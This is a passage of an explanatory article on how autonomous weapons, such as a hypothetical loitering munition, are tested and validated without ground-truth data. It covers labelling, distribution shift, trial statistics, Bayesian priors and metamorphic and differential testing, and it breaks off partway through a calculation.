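# How autonomous weapons are validated when there is no ground-truth data and an adversary is trying to defeat them

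## What does it mean to validate an autonomous weapon, and which data are missing?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and covers weapons as different as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a small aircraft that hunts for tanks. Armed forces have to show that such a weapon is fit for use before the war in which they expect to use it. They do most of this work in peacetime, on test ranges and in simulators, with their own personnel playing the enemy.

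Engineers divide the job in two. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A target-seeking sensor can match its specification line by line and still be useless if the people who wrote the specification forgot about smoke. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), guidance for the Pentagon's own test teams, defines validation as an assessment in "the most realistic environment achievable". For a weapon intended for a future war, the achievable environment may not be very realistic. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples they hold back to tune a model during training. That is a much narrower matter than fitness for war.)

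### A guided bomb on a test range

The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb. A person picks the target and shines a laser at it, and the bomb steers towards the reflected spot. The test team therefore only has to determine whether the bomb goes where the laser points.

The team starts from a written requirement, for example, that nine in ten bombs released from a stated range of heights and speeds land within a stated distance of the aim point. Surveyors fix the exact position of a target on an instrumented test range. An aircraft drops the bomb, radars and cameras track it, and the team measures how far from the target it landed. Each drop is clearly a hit or a miss. The team doesn't need to test every height, because if the bomb flies well from 3,000 metres and from 6,000, the equations of flight give solid grounds to expect the same from 4,500.

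The US Air Force has long tested its weapons in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults during design and check the system against its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative users try to carry out a mission with the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, and a weapon that fails goes back to the engineers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that this process has worked well for most of the service's weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. This is partly because a trained model needs monitoring and retraining as conditions change, and the operational unit that receives it has neither the equipment nor the people to do that.

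The other problem is that the old process relied on human operators without having to test them. The GBU-12's designers built it for fixed targets such as buildings. According to the Department of Defense, crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles, supplying the necessary judgement themselves. If commanders want to use an autonomous weapon in a new way, its testers must produce evidence that its software can handle that use.

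### When the machine also perceives and chooses

The same guidebook breaks an autonomous system's work into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Sensors turn the outside world into digital signals. Software interprets the signals against an internal model of the world, picks a course of action, and passes commands to motors, control surfaces or a warhead. With the laser-guided bomb, a person carries out the orient and decide steps. Validating an autonomous weapon means testing all four steps and the connections between them. Noise or delay in one step can grow into a failure in a later one, so components that each pass their own tests may still fail as a system.

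It is also harder to find the cause when an autonomous system misbehaves than when a bomb fails a test, where the fault is usually in a part such as a fin or a fuse. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a survey from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists the possibilities a tester has to separate. The fault may lie in perception, reasoning or the selection of an action, and any of these faults may come from a coding error, an inadequate algorithm or bad training data.

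Even writing the requirements for an autonomous system is difficult. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who are not autonomy specialists may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which no arm can satisfy at once. They may instead list the objects to avoid, but leave out some that the arm will encounter. Or they may remove the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer to guess. Human operators fill such gaps with common sense, so the people who write requirements have seldom had to notice them.

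### A munition over a hundred square kilometres

Our example is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator marks out a 10 km by 10 km box, launches the munition, and takes no further part. Its software uses an ordinary camera and an infrared camera to look for one type of armoured vehicle. The box also contains civilian traffic and decoys, and the enemy is jamming radio links and satellite navigation.

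To test it, somebody needs a reference standard, meaning the yardstick against which to judge a result. The yardstick may be a measured truth, an expert panel, a human operator's performance or a written requirement. Testers also need reference data, or ground truth: recorded cases whose right answer they know independently of the system under test. (A certification standard is a different thing, a published document that tells an authority what evidence it must see before it approves a system.)

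A requirement can be clear even when no data exist to test it. For example, a ministry could require that the munition attack a civilian vehicle no more than once in 10,000 engagements. Testing this would take recordings of encounters with civilian vehicles in the country where the war will take place, while people flee and the enemy hides among them. No archive holds such recordings.

Testers can also have data but no usable standard for acceptable performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume on AI components, gives the example of a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks. If the contract rewards the developer for catching attacks, training will tend to increase false alarms, possibly until troops can no longer use the device. Air samples can't show how many false alarms a commander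 would accept for each additional attack detected, so a person has to decide that, preferably before training starts.

### No true label

Testers call any procedure that decides whether a system's output in a test was right a test oracle. For the guided bomb, measuring the miss distance with a tape measure would be enough. For the munition's image recognition, the usual oracle is a label, which a person gives each picture to record whether it shows the vehicle. In supervised learning, the model learns from one set of labelled pictures, and testers then score it on others.

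Two standard scores show how much rests on the labels. Recall is the share of real target vehicles that the software finds:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

On a test range, the testers can fill in every term because they parked the vehicles themselves. In infrared footage from a real conflict, the labels come from an analyst who saw the same heat signature as the software and may have misjudged it. The number of misses is probably the least reliable term, because a vehicle hidden well enough that nobody noticed it is never recorded. Recall calculated from combat footage is therefore likely to overstate the software's performance.

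More effort can reduce this problem, but the Department of Defense notes that labelling military data takes specialist knowledge and that doing it by hand is slow and often inadequate. Government evaluators also cannot use some labelled data, because vendors may treat them as proprietary and refuse to share them, or may label them using their own scheme.

### No representative sample of a future war

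A dataset can be labelled correctly and still contain the wrong cases. The AI guidebook distinguishes verifying data, which includes checking whether people have labelled them correctly, from validating data, which means checking whether they cover the intended mission and represent it statistically. Ten thousand correctly labelled pictures of a captured vehicle on a dry range in bright sun would do well on verification but badly on validation.

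Representative data for validating a weapon are scarce and can also be deliberately misleading. The Department of Defense states in its chapter on data that realistic records of how adversaries will behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that adversary nations actively hide such data and mislead American observers about their plans, capabilities and tactics. It also describes intelligence data as inherently uncertain. Testers therefore have to decide what to test for using evidence that comes partly from people who want the test to be wrong, a problem few other branches of engineering face.

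A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The National Academies treat it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. In its 2021 report on data and military autonomy, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) expects failures to be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate, because conflict obstructs the collection of complete and accurate data that match those used in development. This prediction doesn't include a failure rate, which is what a commander would most like to have.

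A shift can ruin a good score even when the software has not changed. In an invented example, the munition recognises 95% of the target vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. In a box with five target vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it flags on average 4.75 targets and 2 civilian vehicles, so about 70% of its alarms are correct. If refugees then fill a road through the box and raise the number of civilian vehicles to 2,000, the munition flags on average 20 of them, and fewer than one alarm in five is correct. A test team could have measured both error rates perfectly and still not know which situation the weapon would meet.

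Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. A Department of Defense guidebook lists ten weather factors that can affect an autonomous system, such as sun angle and visibility, along with eight terrain factors and seven for background clutter. If each of these 25 factors took only three values, there would be 3<sup>25</sup> combinations, or about 847 billion, not counting anything the enemy does. The guidebook's own estimate is billions to trillions.

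A large number of combinations mattered less for the guided bomb, because its testers could reason from one drop to the next. The AI guidebook explains why this fails for machine learning. Comprehensive testing of a complicated system depends on interpolating between test points and extrapolating beyond them, but machine learning has no underlying theory that predicts what happens between those points, and a small change in input can produce a large change in output. If the munition recognises its target with the sun at 20 degrees and at 40, testers have no equation to predict whether it will do so at 30. How much a limited number of trials can prove is therefore more a statistical question than an engineering one.

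### No agreed right action

Even with perfect labels and a perfect sample, a test team could not always determine which action is correct. Suppose a munition with four minutes of battery left has found a real enemy vehicle, parked 60 metres from a bus that may still have passengers aboard. It could attack, wait in case the bus leaves, or abandon the attack and crash in a field, in which case the vehicle may fire on friendly troops that evening. Experienced officers may well disagree about what it should do, even with the whole scene in front of them.

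The Department of Defense lists among its data problems the task of analysing tests of complex operations that have no established correct solutions. Under ethics, it also notes that conflicting priorities can leave no single best action. In these cases a tester can record what the weapon did, but needs a rule chosen by somebody in authority to mark it right or wrong, and collecting more data does not produce that rule.

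The lack of ground-truth data affects training methods differently. Supervised learning assumes a known correct output for every input. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices in pursuit of a goal, without a known correct output for each choice. If a munition learned its search pattern or when to attack this way, there would be a record of how often it succeeded, but only by the measure of success its developers had chosen to reward.

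### What the testers know

Before a war, the munition's test team would probably be in something like this position.

| Matter | What the testers know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Target vehicle | Its shape and heat signature, from photographs and perhaps a captured example | How its crews will camouflage, modify or overload it |
| The area | The box is 100 square kilometres, and the software works on maps and satellite images | Which country the box will be in, and what shelling will have done to it |
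| Civilian traffic | Peacetime traffic counts | Who will stay, who will flee, and in what vehicles |
| Decoys | The designs that the enemy has already shown | The designs that the enemy is holding back |
| Jamming | How the munition behaves under the testers' own jammers | The frequencies and power the enemy keeps for wartime |
| The software | Its code, and its training data if the vendor shares them | Which features of an image lead it to call something a target |
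| The right action | The written rules for using the weapon | The answer in cases where those rules conflict |

Engineers who run short of test data normally fall back on reading the design and working out what it must do. This largely fails with machine learning, and the Department of Defense uses the term black box for components whose reasoning nobody can see. The patterns a trained model relies on are not programmed by anyone and depend on the training data as well as the code, so inspecting the algorithm may reveal very little about them. The guidebook describes a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but actually brakes for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would pass any test in which the only red objects were stop signs. The munition might likewise have learned to recognise the tracks that heavy vehicles leave in soft ground rather than the vehicles themselves,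 and its testers would have no reason to suspect this until it flew over a tarmac road or a farm with tractors.

The guidebook adds that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even when they contain no machine learning. Haugh and colleagues hoped in 2018 that "cognitive instrumentation", which means measuring the internal states of the decision-making software, would partly show how it reaches its decisions. They also cautioned that a complete set of these measurements would usually be too complicated for anyone to understand, and that too small a set would explain nothing. For now, the evidence that a learned component works comes mainly from its behaviour in tests, so missing test cases are a more serious problem than they would be for a bomb.

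### Why self-driving cars have it easier

Like autonomous weapons, driverless cars perceive and make choices in public, and their mistakes can kill. But their makers can collect data on the roads where the cars will drive, whereas an army cannot rehearse in the enemy's streets. Waymo, the largest source of such data, had covered more than 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix. Quartz (2026) reports, as a limitation of those data, that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. That restriction also makes validation easier, because a car's operating envelope, the stated set of conditions in which its makers claim that it works, can be a set of streets they have already driven many times.

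The cars can also be measured against human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and finds 82% fewer that cause injury. Independent researchers cited in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, disputes that such numbers show software driving better than people, because every company still relies on remote human operators. The objection seems fair, but it only affects who deserves credit for the safety record, which exists either way. The munition has no comparable baseline, such as a count of wrongful attacks per thousand human engagements, and militaries, as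 Cummings points out, do not share their performance problems.

Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now studies autonomy, also found reason to worry about relying on tests before deployment. She sorted self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four types. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car typically brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% involved missed detections and 7% involved planning mistakes. Designers had anticipated only the last two types, so some 83% of the crashes were of types discovered after the cars were on real roads. Companies can change the software in response, and some of their fleets keep collecting the data needed to do so. The National Academies describe systems that selectively record the moments when the software and a human driver disagree. A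 munition that destroys itself on use sends back much less data, and the jamming in the box may block even that.

All of this happened on roads where hardly anyone was trying to make the cars fail. Other drivers are careless, and a few are malicious, but they don't usually study a car's software in order to defeat it. An adaptive adversary studies a system and changes its own behaviour to make the system fail. Such an adversary has good reason to look for errors in a munition like a car's braking at shadows, and to keep them secret until the war.

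## How much can a finite number of trials prove?

Suppose a test team flies the munition over an area containing both target vehicles and civilian ones. Each flight is one trial, and the munition fails if it attacks anything other than a target. After a few hundred flights without a failure, the team wants to know what failure rate it can claim.

If the munition fails each trial with probability p, and the trials do not influence one another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence. That means flying enough trials that a munition with a failure rate of p or worse would get through them cleanly at most one time in 20:

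(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is very close to −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is very close to −p. So, to a good approximation:

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the munition fails once or twice, the team can still make its claim, but it needs more trials, enough that the chances of zero, one or two failures add up to 0.05 or less.

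| Failure rate the team wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A team that stops after 299 trials with one failure can claim a failure rate below about 1.6%, and with two failures below about 2.1%. It should also decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow before it starts. If it plans 299 trials with no failures, sees one failure and extends the test to 473 trials, a munition with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because the team has given it two chances. Sequential tests, which let a team look at results as they arrive, avoid this problem by fixing the stopping rules in advance.

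The test can also reject good munitions. One with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed 1%, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. A team can reduce this risk by planning a test that tolerates a few failures, but that requires more flights.

Showing that a weapon meets the ministry's hypothetical limit of one attack on a civilian vehicle in 10,000 engagements would take 29,956 trials without such an attack. Running ten trials every day, that would take more than eight years.

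### Very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to autonomous weapons, because some aircraft computers are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. Software doesn't wear out, but it receives a random sequence of inputs from the outside world, some of which expose a design fault. They therefore treat each input as a trial with a constant probability of failure. If the requirement is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the average time to a failure is about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

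Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement still requires too much testing time. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

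Redundancy can greatly reduce errors if the redundant parts rarely fail together. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the three versions vote, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found many more shared failures than independent versions would have produced. The munition's designers might face the same problem if they required its ordinary and infrared cameras to agree before an attack. A bulldozer with tracks and a warm engine could fool both cameras at once, so the team can't simply multiply their error rates.

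Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They argued that an observer with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run without failure for some time, should give it only an even chance of running that long again. To expect a billion hours at even odds, the observer would have to watch a billion hours first. They also analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and in some large systems about a third of the faults each showed up only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

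*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing some deaths, and would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

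Waymo has now driven 270 million miles, close to the smaller figure, but largely while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that companies could not drive that far before releasing the cars to the public still looks right. They also found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo's record supports this too, as the company reports a statistically significant difference from human drivers in Atlanta after about 5.4 million miles there.

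How much of this applies to the munition depends on the failure rate its users can tolerate. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, since designers trade some safety for sophistication that protects against the enemy. The infeasibility arguments apply if a ministry wants a failure rate as low as passengers expect of an airliner, but not if it can accept 1%, because 299 flights are feasible. Even a rate of one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements may not be very reassuring, since it would mean about ten in a war with 100,000 engagements.

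### Using what the team already knows

Bayesian statistics lets the team use what it knew before the first flight, which the rule of three leaves out. The team writes down beforehand how plausible it finds each possible failure rate, which statisticians call a prior, and updates those plausibilities with each result. It can then state the probability that the munition's failure rate is below 1%. The 95% in the classical method describes how often the test would catch a bad munition, though many readers mistake it for that probability.

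Without useful prior knowledge, the Bayesian method saves almost no trials. If the team considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, it needs 298 clean trials to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. It needs only 98 new ones if it can justify a more favourable prior that carries the same weight as 200 clean trials already flown.

The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics for autonomous systems for this reason. The difficulty is in justifying the 200. Littlewood and Strigini examined what a strong prior for software might rest on and found each source weaker than engineers tend to assume:

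- Experience with similar products counts only if the new product really is similar, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.
- A developer's good record helps a little. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five still leave a one-in-seven chance of failure.
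- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one alone, though they judge that the improvement is not dramatic. In one of their examples, an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the system has those odds before the test begins.

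For the munition, the best basis for a prior is probably a set of flights, scored by someone other than the vendor, in which an earlier version with the same sensors flew over similar ground against similar vehicles. The team might decide that each old flight is worth half a new one, so that 400 old flights count as 200. There is no mathematical reason to choose a half rather than a tenth, and at a tenth the team would need 258 new flights instead of 98.

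Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to replace some of that judgement with a calculation. The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped to fund their research. From independent recorded runs in one environment, they estimate a range for each of the vision system's error probabilities, then guarantee safety only up to the highest chance of an unsafe run that those ranges allow. They then use runs from a new environment and Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the system's error rates there fall within the same ranges, in which case the guarantee still applies.

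This seems a more honest way to reuse old trials than assuming they still count. But Peper and colleagues have so far demonstrated it only on a synthetic navigation task and a standard toy problem in which a car climbs a hill. It also needs runs from the new environment, which for the munition is a future war, so they can't be collected in advance.

### Billions of combinations

A failure rate is an average over conditions, so it can be low even if the munition always fails in one rare condition. Suppose it attacks the wrong vehicle whenever there is fresh snow under low sun, and that these conditions occur together in one engagement in 1,000. A team flying 299 trials in a realistic mix of conditions has about a 26% chance of encountering that combination. The team could truthfully report a failure rate below 1% without ever discovering the problem.

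The Department of Defense treats this as a question of coverage, meaning the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. This differs from what programmers call "code coverage", the share of a program's code that a test runs, which shows little about whether the whole system has been tested in enough situations. Testers can't try billions of combinations of conditions, so they have to choose a small set that reveals as much as possible.

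Testers can choose runs using a covering array, a list of test runs in which every pair of values from two different factors appears at least once. In the example below, four factors with three values each have 81 possible combinations, but nine runs cover every pair.

| Run | Light | Weather | Ground | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Grass | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Haze | Sand | Netted |
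| 3 | Day | Rain | Tarmac | Muddy |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Sand | Muddy |
| 5 | Dusk | Haze | Tarmac | Clean |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Grass | Netted |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Tarmac | Netted |
| 8 | Night | Haze | Grass | Muddy |
| 9 | Night | Rain | Sand | Clean |

The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of factors. The 25 weather, terrain and clutter factors, at three values each, have 847 billion possible combinations, but about 20 runs can cover every pair of factor values, and on the order of a hundred can cover every set of three.

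The saving depends on the assumption that few faults need many conditions at once. An array that covers pairs will find a fault triggered by one value or a pair of values, but may miss one that requires three. The nine runs above never include a netted vehicle at night in rain. For ordinary software, engineers can often defend the assumption because programmers write explicit branches that depend on a handful of variables. It is harder to defend for the munition's image recognition, because a neural network combines all its inputs at every step. The array also tries each combination only once or a few times, which will reveal a fault that occurs every time but could easily miss one that occurs one time in five.

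Designed experiments estimate how much each factor changes performance. The team varies several factors at once in a planned pattern, so that every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. With four factors at two values each, such as light, weather, ground and vehicle, a full experiment takes 16 runs. A standard half-size version takes eight and still compares four runs at one value of each factor with four at the other, such as four in daylight with four at night. But those eight runs cannot separate the joint effect of light and weather from that of ground and vehicle. If the munition does badly, the team must either assume that one of these joint effects is negligible or fly the other eight runs.

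Testers would learn very little from eight hits or misses, so it helps to record a finer measure, such as the distance at which the munition first recognises the target. Even then, testing at two or three values of a variable shows how the munition performs between them only if performance changes smoothly, an assumption that machine learning undermines.

Department of Defense rules require this kind of statistical planning, and the department's guidance recommends using the results of each round of tests to choose the conditions for the next. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting trials no longer resemble a random sample of real engagements, so the team can't apply the rule of three to them directly. It probably needs two sets of flights, one to seek out difficult combinations and another to estimate how often the munition will fail in use.

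### What the numbers take for granted

The 299 flights support a 1% claim only if they are independent, and on a real range they may not be. If the team flies 30 sorties with ten passes over the same vehicles on each, the light and the vehicles' positions hardly change within a sortie, so a munition that succeeds on the first pass will probably succeed on the other nine. With a correlation of 0.5 between passes on the same sortie, a standard correction from survey sampling reduces the 300 passes to the equivalent of about 55 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1% to more than 5%.

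The trials must also present conditions in the same proportions as the munition will encounter in use, because the reliability of software depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another, because they had no way to describe how demanding an environment is. This is a problem for a company whose customers use a program in different ways, but it is worse for a weapon, because an enemy who discovers the snow problem can choose to attack when it snows.

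The munition must also stay the same throughout the trials for them to be counted together. If it fails on flight 200 and engineers correct the software, the first 199 flights tested only the old version. Most statistical models of debugging assume that each fix works. Littlewood and Strigini object that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the corrected program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

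With a trained model it is even harder to argue that an update leaves most of the system untouched. Retraining the munition to recognise a new type of camouflage can alter numerical weights throughout the network, and so change how it responds to images unrelated to camouflage. The team should replay the old test cases, but the developers may already have tuned the software to pass them. Under the strict rule, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update. A munition updated monthly during a war would need 3,588 clean trials a year to keep its 1% claim. In practice, a team would want to carry over some earlier evidence, and would then have to justify a prior again after each update.

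Finally, somebody has to score every trial correctly. If the scorers miss half of the munition's failures, 299 trials with no recorded failure rule out only failure rates above 2%, rather than above 1%. Faster computers don't remove this problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed) can be trusted.

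## How can a system's answers be checked when nobody holds the right ones?

Testers can count failures only if they can recognise them. In recordings from a real conflict, nobody may know whether the object a munition picked out was an armoured vehicle, a decoy or a tractor. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones the test-oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects, notes that outside trivial cases nobody has an oracle that always gives the right answer.

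Real oracles can be unsound, meaning they accept some incorrect answers, or incomplete, meaning they reject some correct ones. A scorer who passes an attack on a well-made decoy is an unsound oracle, and the mistake may put a bad weapon into service. If camouflage stops him from recognizing a real tank and he fails the attack on it, he is an incomplete oracle and may cause a good weapon to be rejected.

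Some failures can be recognized without knowing the right answer. *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test driving software using only such failures. One program drops or alters messages between parts of the software, and a search algorithm looks for the changes that cause the most trouble. Another program checks for software crashes, vehicles that stop moving, runs that take too long, and collisions. The munition can also fail in obvious ways, such as flying out of its box or diving at empty ground, but it could avoid all of these failures and still attack a bus.

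Testers also have to decide which answers to check. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that perception, reasoning and the choice of action each need a separate comparison with the truth. To check perception, testers read out the munition's internal picture of the world (a vehicle of a certain type, at a certain position, moving at a certain speed) and compare it with what was really there. Sparrow and colleagues expect that even translating this picture into terms people can check will be difficult, because it may look nothing like a human one. What counts as correct also depends on the mission. An error of 20 metres in a vehicle's position hardly matters while the munition is searching, but matters a lot if there is a bus 20 metres away.

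### Relations between answers

Testers often know how two answers should be related even when they don't know either answer. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates e<sup>x</sup>. Multiplying e<sup>0.3</sup> by e<sup>−0.3</sup> must give 1, so if the program's answers for the two don't multiply to 1, at least one of them is wrong. A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation, and checking a program against such rules is called metamorphic testing.

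For the munition, the team would take an unlabelled picture in which the software reports a target, change it in a way that has a predictable effect on the right answer, and run the software again.

| Change | What should happen | Fault that it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an overhead picture through 90 degrees | Same vehicle type | The software only knows vehicles facing certain ways |
| Paint out the marks that the vehicle left in the ground | Same vehicle type | The software recognises tracks in mud, not vehicles |
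| Replace the vehicle with the surrounding ground | No target | The software relies on the surroundings |
| Add haze | Confidence stays the same or falls | Confidence has little to do with what is visible |
| Move the vehicle's coordinates outside the box | No attack | The software mishandles the boundary |

Computers can make many of these changes automatically. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article on military testing, describes DeepTest, a tool that alters brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation, and searches for the combinations most likely to cause errors. If the munition picks its search route partly at random, two runs will differ even when nothing is wrong, so testers have to compare averages over many runs.

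The results give a minimum error rate. Suppose both pictures in each pair should get the same answer, but the software gives different answers in 8% of pairs. It must be wrong about at least one picture in each of those mismatched pairs, so its error rate over all the pictures is at least 4%.

Passing the rotation test is fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because the test sets only a lower limit on the number of errors. Software that called every vehicle a target would pass perfectly. Software that mistook a decoy for a tank would also pass, because the two still look alike when turned through 90 degrees.

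The relations can also be wrong. Enough haze will hide any vehicle, so someone has to judge how much the team can add before it is no longer fair to expect the system to report the same vehicle type. Barr and colleagues consider discovering relations the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing, since people mostly have to think of them one by one. Painting out the track marks would reveal whether a munition relies on them, but the team would only try this if someone suspected that it did.

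### Comparing independent systems

In differential testing, a team gives the same input to two or more systems and investigates when they disagree. A ministry might buy a second recogniser from another company and run it alongside the munition's own software on 100,000 unlabelled pictures. If they disagree about 6% of the pictures, analysts have 6,000 to examine instead of 100,000. At least one recogniser must also have an error rate of 3% or more.

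Nobody looks at the pictures the recognisers agree on, so the method depends on their rarely making the same mistake. By the early 1980s, some engineers were proposing to test safety-critical software this way. They would have two teams write the same program separately, run both versions on huge numbers of cases, and accept any output on which the two agreed.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption this proposal relies on in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They checked its answers against those of a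 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two if their failures had been independent.

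The students seem to have made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

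Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy. Knight and Leveson had already warned that the experiment covered only one application. Its result has held up well in a recent repetition, though on the same application. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would be expected in a million tests, but there were 429. Many of the agents had confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents, though none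 of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any of the million tests.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They consider this strong evidence that redundancy is useful. But more than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two good programs can easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting only reduced the number of failures from 429 to 419, probably because the majority in those groups shared the circle mistake. Voting seems to be almost useless against a shared misunderstanding, though it is good at removing errors that only one program makes.

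The munition's two recognisers might easily make the same mistakes. Their developers may have trained them on the same public photographs of the same vehicle, with labels from people who attended the same course. Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, possibly across a whole force at once, so comparing two copies of the munition would not reveal those failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot prove that systems fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. A team can still reduce shared errors, probably, by pairing a camera-based recogniser with one that uses radar echoes instead of a second camera-based one, although an enemy can build a decoy with a heater and a metal skin to fool both.

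After a software update, testers can use the previous version as the second system and look only at the pictures where the answer has changed. This finds new faults with little work, but it misses any old mistake that the update didn't fix.

### People as the yardstick

When two systems disagree, a person usually decides which is right. People also supply most of the labels in machine learning, so the labels used to check a system include their mistakes.

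Suppose that the munition's software is right about 95% of pictures and the analysts' labels are right about 90%. Each picture either shows a target or doesn't, and the software's errors are independent of the analysts'. The software and the labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

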